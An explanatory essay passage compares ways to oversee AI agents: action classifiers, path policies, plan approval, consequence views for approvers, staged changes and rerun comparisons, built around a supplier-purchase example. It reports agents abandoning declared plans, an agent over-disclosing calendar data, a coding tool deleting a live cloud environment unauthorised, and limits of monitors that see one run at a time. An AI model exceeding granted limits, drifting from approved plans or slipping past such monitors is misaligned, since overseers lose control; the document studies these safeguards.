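That approver can be a program. Anthropic designed Claude Code's classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending passwords to an outside site. A user who wants to take such an action must run the command personally or leave the mode that uses the classifier. The classifier also checks where uploaded code would end up, because a command that is routine with a private repository would leak the code if the repository were public. After the safety company Apollo Research tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it, which cut the share of attacks it missed from 12 to 7 per cent.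 Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the classifier misses dangerous actions in ordinary use.

Approving each step takes more work as the number of steps grows, and people who face many requests approve nearly all of them. A classifier removes most of that work, but it checks for dangerous actions, and some harm comes only from the combined effect of many actions. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task for which the user had agreed to a limited amount of disclosure. The agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each action was individually permissible. A guard that compared each action with the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A guard that tracked total disclosure prevented every breach and blocked nothing in 120 harmless runs.

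*Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a similar combination as a general design. Each high-impact action needs a single-use approval for that exact action, while a program enforces cumulative budgets and looks for prohibited combinations. These checks work when somebody has set a limit and each step counts towards it, but the supplier example has no such limit.

### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues propose a general way to judge an action by what came before it. They define a policy as a function:

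π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

*A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose and risk level. *P* is the path so far, *s* is the proposed action, and Σ is the organisation's current state, such as which agents have opened which confidential files. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

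Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path. It returns 0 if this agent may take this type of action and 1 otherwise. An agent permitted to read customer records and send email can therefore email anyone after reading any customer record.

In one of their examples, an agent prepares a report and emails it outside the company. The company labels its data by sensitivity. The policy returns 0 for any action that keeps data inside. For an external email, it returns the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has accessed, divided by the scale's maximum. Suppose the scale runs to 5, and the agent has read public competitor prices (0) and customer records (3). The email scores 3/5, or 0.6. If the agent had read only the prices, the same email would score 0.

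A component called the policy engine combines the scores of all the policies that apply. If a second policy gives the email 0.5, the combined score is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.8. Depending on the score, the engine lets the action through, pauses it or blocks it. During a pause, the engine can give the agent a hint or ask a person for approval. The combining rule can cause trouble when many policies each return a low score. Ten scores of 0.1 combine to 0.65, which might block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

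Kaptein and colleagues treat human approval as another step in the path, which can also go wrong. A policy can refuse external actions by a high-risk agent until the path contains a recorded approval. The important decisions are then when to ask someone, what to show them and what their approval allows. This is a sensible place for human judgement, but the recorded approval satisfies the policy even if the person read nothing.

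Somebody also has to write the rules in advance. A rule could stop the purchasing agent from drafting a memo for one supplier until a buyer has chosen between price and reliability. That would interrupt the run just before the agent commits to a supplier, but whoever wrote the rule would need to have noticed the conflict that everyone in the example missed. A broader rule, such as one requiring a buyer to state their priorities before any purchase above a certain value, would need less foresight but would also interrupt many purchases that involve no conflict.

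The framework is untested, because the paper reports no experiment. Its reference implementation treats scores as severity ratings, since nobody has enough records of real violations to convert the scores into probabilities. A score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60 per cent of such emails break the policy. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's behaviour can drift through changes that each stay below the threshold, which resembles the problem that path policies are supposed to solve.

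### Approving a plan that the agent may not follow

A person can also approve the trajectory in advance, as a plan. This takes one review instead of many, while every option is still open. But approving a plan may switch off later checks. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) says that accepting a plan moves the session into a mode where a classifier reviews actions or where edits go through automatically. It warns that this isn't blanket permission for any method.

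Agents often depart from their plans. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write plans and carry them out in four kinds of task, including web browsing and fixing software. A run passed only if the agent completed every checkable step in the planned order, though it could do other things in between. Between 12 and 68 per cent of runs passed, depending on the model and the task. Agents followed longer plans less often. In one web task, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39 per cent of plans with four or five steps but 6 per cent of those with more than ten.

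An agent may serve its user better by departing from a bad plan. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that agents fixed more bugs when they followed the standard plan, but did worse with a poor plan than with none. Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps reduced departures and improved results. Users do mind when an agent changes course, however. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of problems that users reported with delegated work, 11.5 per cent of reports involved an agent departing from the expected course, such as an agreed plan.

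Software can enforce a plan instead of relying on the agent to remember it. When Oota and colleagues used programs that imposed the planned structure, success on simulated household tasks rose from 48 to 92 per cent, and on software repairs from 36 to 44 per cent. *Loop Engineering* (2026) ties each approval to one version of a plan, so a revised plan needs a new approval. This stops an agent from using an old approval for new work, but frequent revisions would bring back the repeated requests that plan approval was meant to avoid.

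Approval can also come too early, since nobody may know before the search that the choice will be between a cheap supplier and a reliable one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests authorising a limited exploration first, then a plan based on what the agent has learned. A packaging director who approved the plan after the search would know which suppliers the agent had found, but not which ones it had missed.

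### Showing the approver what the steps add up to

People can approve a single action in light of the whole trajectory if they are shown the history. Hossain and colleagues compared four ways of showing it. Each of 80 volunteers made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which would have violated the user's instructions.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
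|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last version, the consequence view, stated the combined effect in plain words, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Most of the improvement came simply from giving people more information. After adjustment, the consequence view did 7.9 points better than the log, but the plausible range ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When a violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with both the log and the consequence view.

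At these speeds, approving four steps from short descriptions would take about 65 seconds, roughly twice as long as one decision with the consequence view. That favours fewer reviews with more detail in each. But the volunteers expected to find violations, and half the requests contained one. People who see a violation once a month would probably read less carefully.

A consequence statement can also mislead. The program that writes it tracks which files came from which others, and an approver may believe a confident statement that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues recommend linking every statement to its evidence and clearly marking any gaps, but they haven't tested whether people catch false statements.

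For the packaging order, a useful statement would be "This contract goes to the cheaper supplier, but another supplier delivers more reliably." To write it, the program would need information about supplier B and some indication that reliability matters. In the experiment, the user said what mattered in the instructions.

### Permission for operations, harm in outcomes

Huang argues that approval should attach to outcomes, because users grant permission for operations but the harm comes from what those operations produce. Engineers at Amazon, for instance, had permission to use a coding tool. The tool deleted and recreated a cloud environment, which caused a 13-hour outage, but nobody had authorised it to choose that repair. Huang favours workflows in which the user approves the desired end state before the agent writes any code.

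The Amazon case supports step approval at least as well as end-state approval, since a reviewer who saw a command to delete a live environment could have stopped it. Huang's argument is stronger for the supplier example, where no single command looks wrong. The user also has to keep the agreed end state somewhere the agent can't lose it, because an agent's memory system can drop instructions, as OpenClaw's did.

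Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition", in which one party delegates a task only if the result can be checked precisely. If the result is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the system splits the task into smaller pieces until each can be checked. The checker could be a set of software tests, a certified human expert or a panel of adjudicators. They also propose withholding payment for a period during which the delegator can challenge the result.

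Splitting the task works well for code that must pass tests, but it can make things worse when the task involves a choice between competing priorities. Someone can check whether the purchasing agent searched the right records, sorted correctly by total cost, quoted the figures accurately and used a fair headline. All four checks would pass, but none would cover the subjective part of the task, which was the choice between price and reliability. Tomašev and colleagues say that highly subjective tasks usually need a person to specify what matters and give repeated feedback. In the packaging case, that person has to be involved before the task is split, because the split hides the choice they should make.

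### Holding changes until someone approves them

To approve a final effect before it happens, an organisation needs a way to hold it back. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that stages changes, holding the agent's outgoing emails and orders in a queue while the agent works. At the end, the system checks the whole set against the task's constraints, then releases the approved effects or abandons the attempt. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) adds that the system should reverse or compensate for any intermediate change that has already taken effect.

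Staging lets the agent explore without asking for permission at every step, but it doesn't suit every task. A purchasing agent that needs a quotation has to send a request to a real supplier before it can continue. Cancelling an order also doesn't always undo its effects, because the supplier may already have bought materials.

The held change must also be the one the person approved. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, give the login details for an irreversible action to a small separate program, so the agent can't carry out the action itself. Before acting, that program checks that:

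- the required review took place on the path the agent actually followed;
- the approval was made under the policy in force for this task;
- the item is identical to the one the reviewer approved;
- any reuse of an earlier decision, or any automatic approval, meets set conditions.

If a director approves an order for 10,000 boxes and the agent changes it to 12,000, the program blocks the order. The record also includes the evidence the director saw, so an auditor can later check whether that evidence mentioned supplier B.

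Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed such records from 271,035 past cases in code review, translation and writing assistance, which shows that the method is feasible. They didn't compare it with existing approval systems, so their study doesn't show that it prevents more bad decisions.

### The supplier example under each kind of approval

The same purchase looks different to each approver:

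| | What the approver sees | When | What they permit | Human reviews | Could they notice the choice between price and reliability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval | One search, ranking, draft or framing | Before each step | That step | Four | Only by looking beyond the step |
| Plan approval | The intended steps | Before the search | The plan as written | One, plus checks that the agent follows it | Yes, if the plan is specific |
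| Path policy | The path so far | When a policy calls for a person | The next action, given that path | As many as the policies require | Yes, if someone wrote a suitable policy |
| Effect approval | The proposed contract and the memo | Before the contract takes effect | The contract with A | One | Only if supplier B also appears |

Step approval fails in this example. A vague plan would give the director nothing to question, but a specific one works much better. If it reads "search past purchases, sort by total cost, argue from price, present the purchase as a saving", the director sees all four choices together and can ask why delivery doesn't come first.

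The director would also see all four choices by reviewing the completed trajectory, but they would have to read the log, and by then the memo would already be written in favor of A.

Effect approval depends on what the director specifies or sees. Suppose supplier A is cheaper than supplier B, but A delivers 94 per cent of orders on time and B delivers 99 per cent. If the director asked for the cheapest supplier that delivers at least 98 per cent on time, the agent would have to choose B. If the minimum were 90 per cent, it would have to choose A. Either result would be easy to verify, but only because the director had already decided how much reliability the company needed.

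A director who can't state a minimum in advance could still decide well at the end if they saw both bids side by side. A finished recommendation tends to prevent that comparison. The director can reject A, but the memo may give them no reason to, and if the search missed B, they have nothing to compare A with.

### Running the task again from the start

Another remedy is to run the whole task several times and see whether the recommendation changes. In the supplier example, a fresh run picks A with probability 5/16, so the chance that three independent reruns all pick A is (5/16)³, or about 3 per cent. In the other 97 per cent or so of cases, at least one rerun picks B, which would show the director that the choice was open.

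Comparing runs can reveal problems that no single trajectory shows. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell colleagues when its user is free but not why the user is busy. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers ten o'clock. In another, the same slots are free but the meeting is a confidential interview, and the assistant offers eleven. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them suggests that the confidential reason affected the offer.

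A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm provably can't catch this. A run can't differ from itself, so any single run is compatible with an assistant that follows the rule. Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as monitors. When the models judged the steps of a run one at a time, eight never blocked anything in 30 trials and the ninth blocked something in three. When they saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time and one flagged it in 17 of the 30 trials.

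The comparison has to focus on differences in what the agent chooses or offers, rather than in its wording. In a separate test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pandey and colleagues at first thought they had found a leak, but the model had offered the same slots both times and only its wording had varied. For purchases, the supplier's name is easy to compare.

The 97 per cent figure also assumes that the reruns share nothing. If they reuse work from the original run, the chance of finding B falls quickly:

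| What the reruns reuse | Chance that one rerun picks A | Chance that at least one of three picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 97% |
| The search results | 50% | 88% |
| The search results and the ranking | 75% | 58% |
| The search results, the ranking and the draft | 100% | 0% |

Repeating the search may matter most in practice. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (2026) ran 739 questions ten times each through a company's live retrieval system. Most of the differences between runs began when the system planned what to search for. But if B is missing from the database that every run searches, repeating the search won't help.

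Reruns with the same model also have the same tendencies. If the model takes the first option 86 per cent of the time at every step, 90 per cent of fresh runs end in A, and the chance that at least one of three reruns ends in B is only about 26 per cent. The director could then mistake the model's consistency for evidence that A is clearly better.

Using different models helps less than expected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so looking for disagreement would have revealed much more than taking a vote.

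Researchers can estimate how much independent evidence such a group provides. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that *N* answers with an average correlation of ρ carry as much information as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. The formula gives 10/2.89, or about 3.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a stronger overlap, as its title suggests. These studies measured errors on questions with known answers. A shared preference for low prices would have a similar effect on reruns, but its size is unknown.

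When reruns disagree, a person should compare the suppliers. A majority vote of three independent runs would select B about 77 per cent of the time, but only because the example's rules favour B, not because the company values reliability. Reruns use computing time and need staged changes or simulated tools. They take little human time when their results agree, but agreement is weak evidence if the runs share a model and a database.

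### Combinations and the conditions that suit them

Few of these proposals rely on one kind of approval. Anthropic uses a classifier for individual actions, recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and describes customers such as Adobe and Nuro whose engineers review finished code. This combination suits work where dangerous actions can be recognised individually and someone competent can test the result. It suits contested choices less well, because passing a test doesn't show that a result is better than other acceptable ones.

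Kaptein and colleagues would keep instructions, access control and content filters, and add path policies that involve people only in some cases. To use path policies, an organisation needs to know which sequences of steps it wants to prevent and to control the environment in which the agent runs. They advise logging the results of a new policy before letting it block anything. Path policies suit confidential data well because the forbidden combinations are often known in advance.

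Hossain and colleagues suggest that a program block clear violations and send the cases it can't judge to a person, with a statement of what evidence is missing. When their program blocked both kinds of case, harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs of one agent under attack. Completed legitimate tasks fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The approach depends on complete records. When parts of the record were missing, blocking every unclear case cut the completion of legitimate tasks to 76.7 per cent.

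Tomašev and colleagues match the checks to the task. Routine, reversible work can run on standing permissions, while high-stakes work needs permissions that expire with the task and, where appropriate, human approval. Checking only the outcome takes fewer resources, but they call for monitoring the process when a task is long or critical, or when the method matters as much as the result. In a long chain of agents, they would also require an agent at certain points to either accept full liability for what follows or stop and ask the person for renewed authority.

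Pandey and colleagues leave three options for influences that can be detected only by comparing runs: accept some false alarms, audit samples afterwards, or compare runs as they happen. An organisation can also prevent the influence by withholding the information from the agent. For example, a company that doesn't want alphabetical order to affect its purchases could shuffle the list before the agent sees it.

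For the packaging contract, the director could state a minimum delivery record before the search. If they can't, the company could hold the order, run the task again with a fresh search, and show the director both bids before the memo. The extra work is justified for a contract whose failure would stop sales for a week. With many small orders, someone responsible for the whole batch can more easily notice that B never wins. For paper clips, a spending limit is enough.
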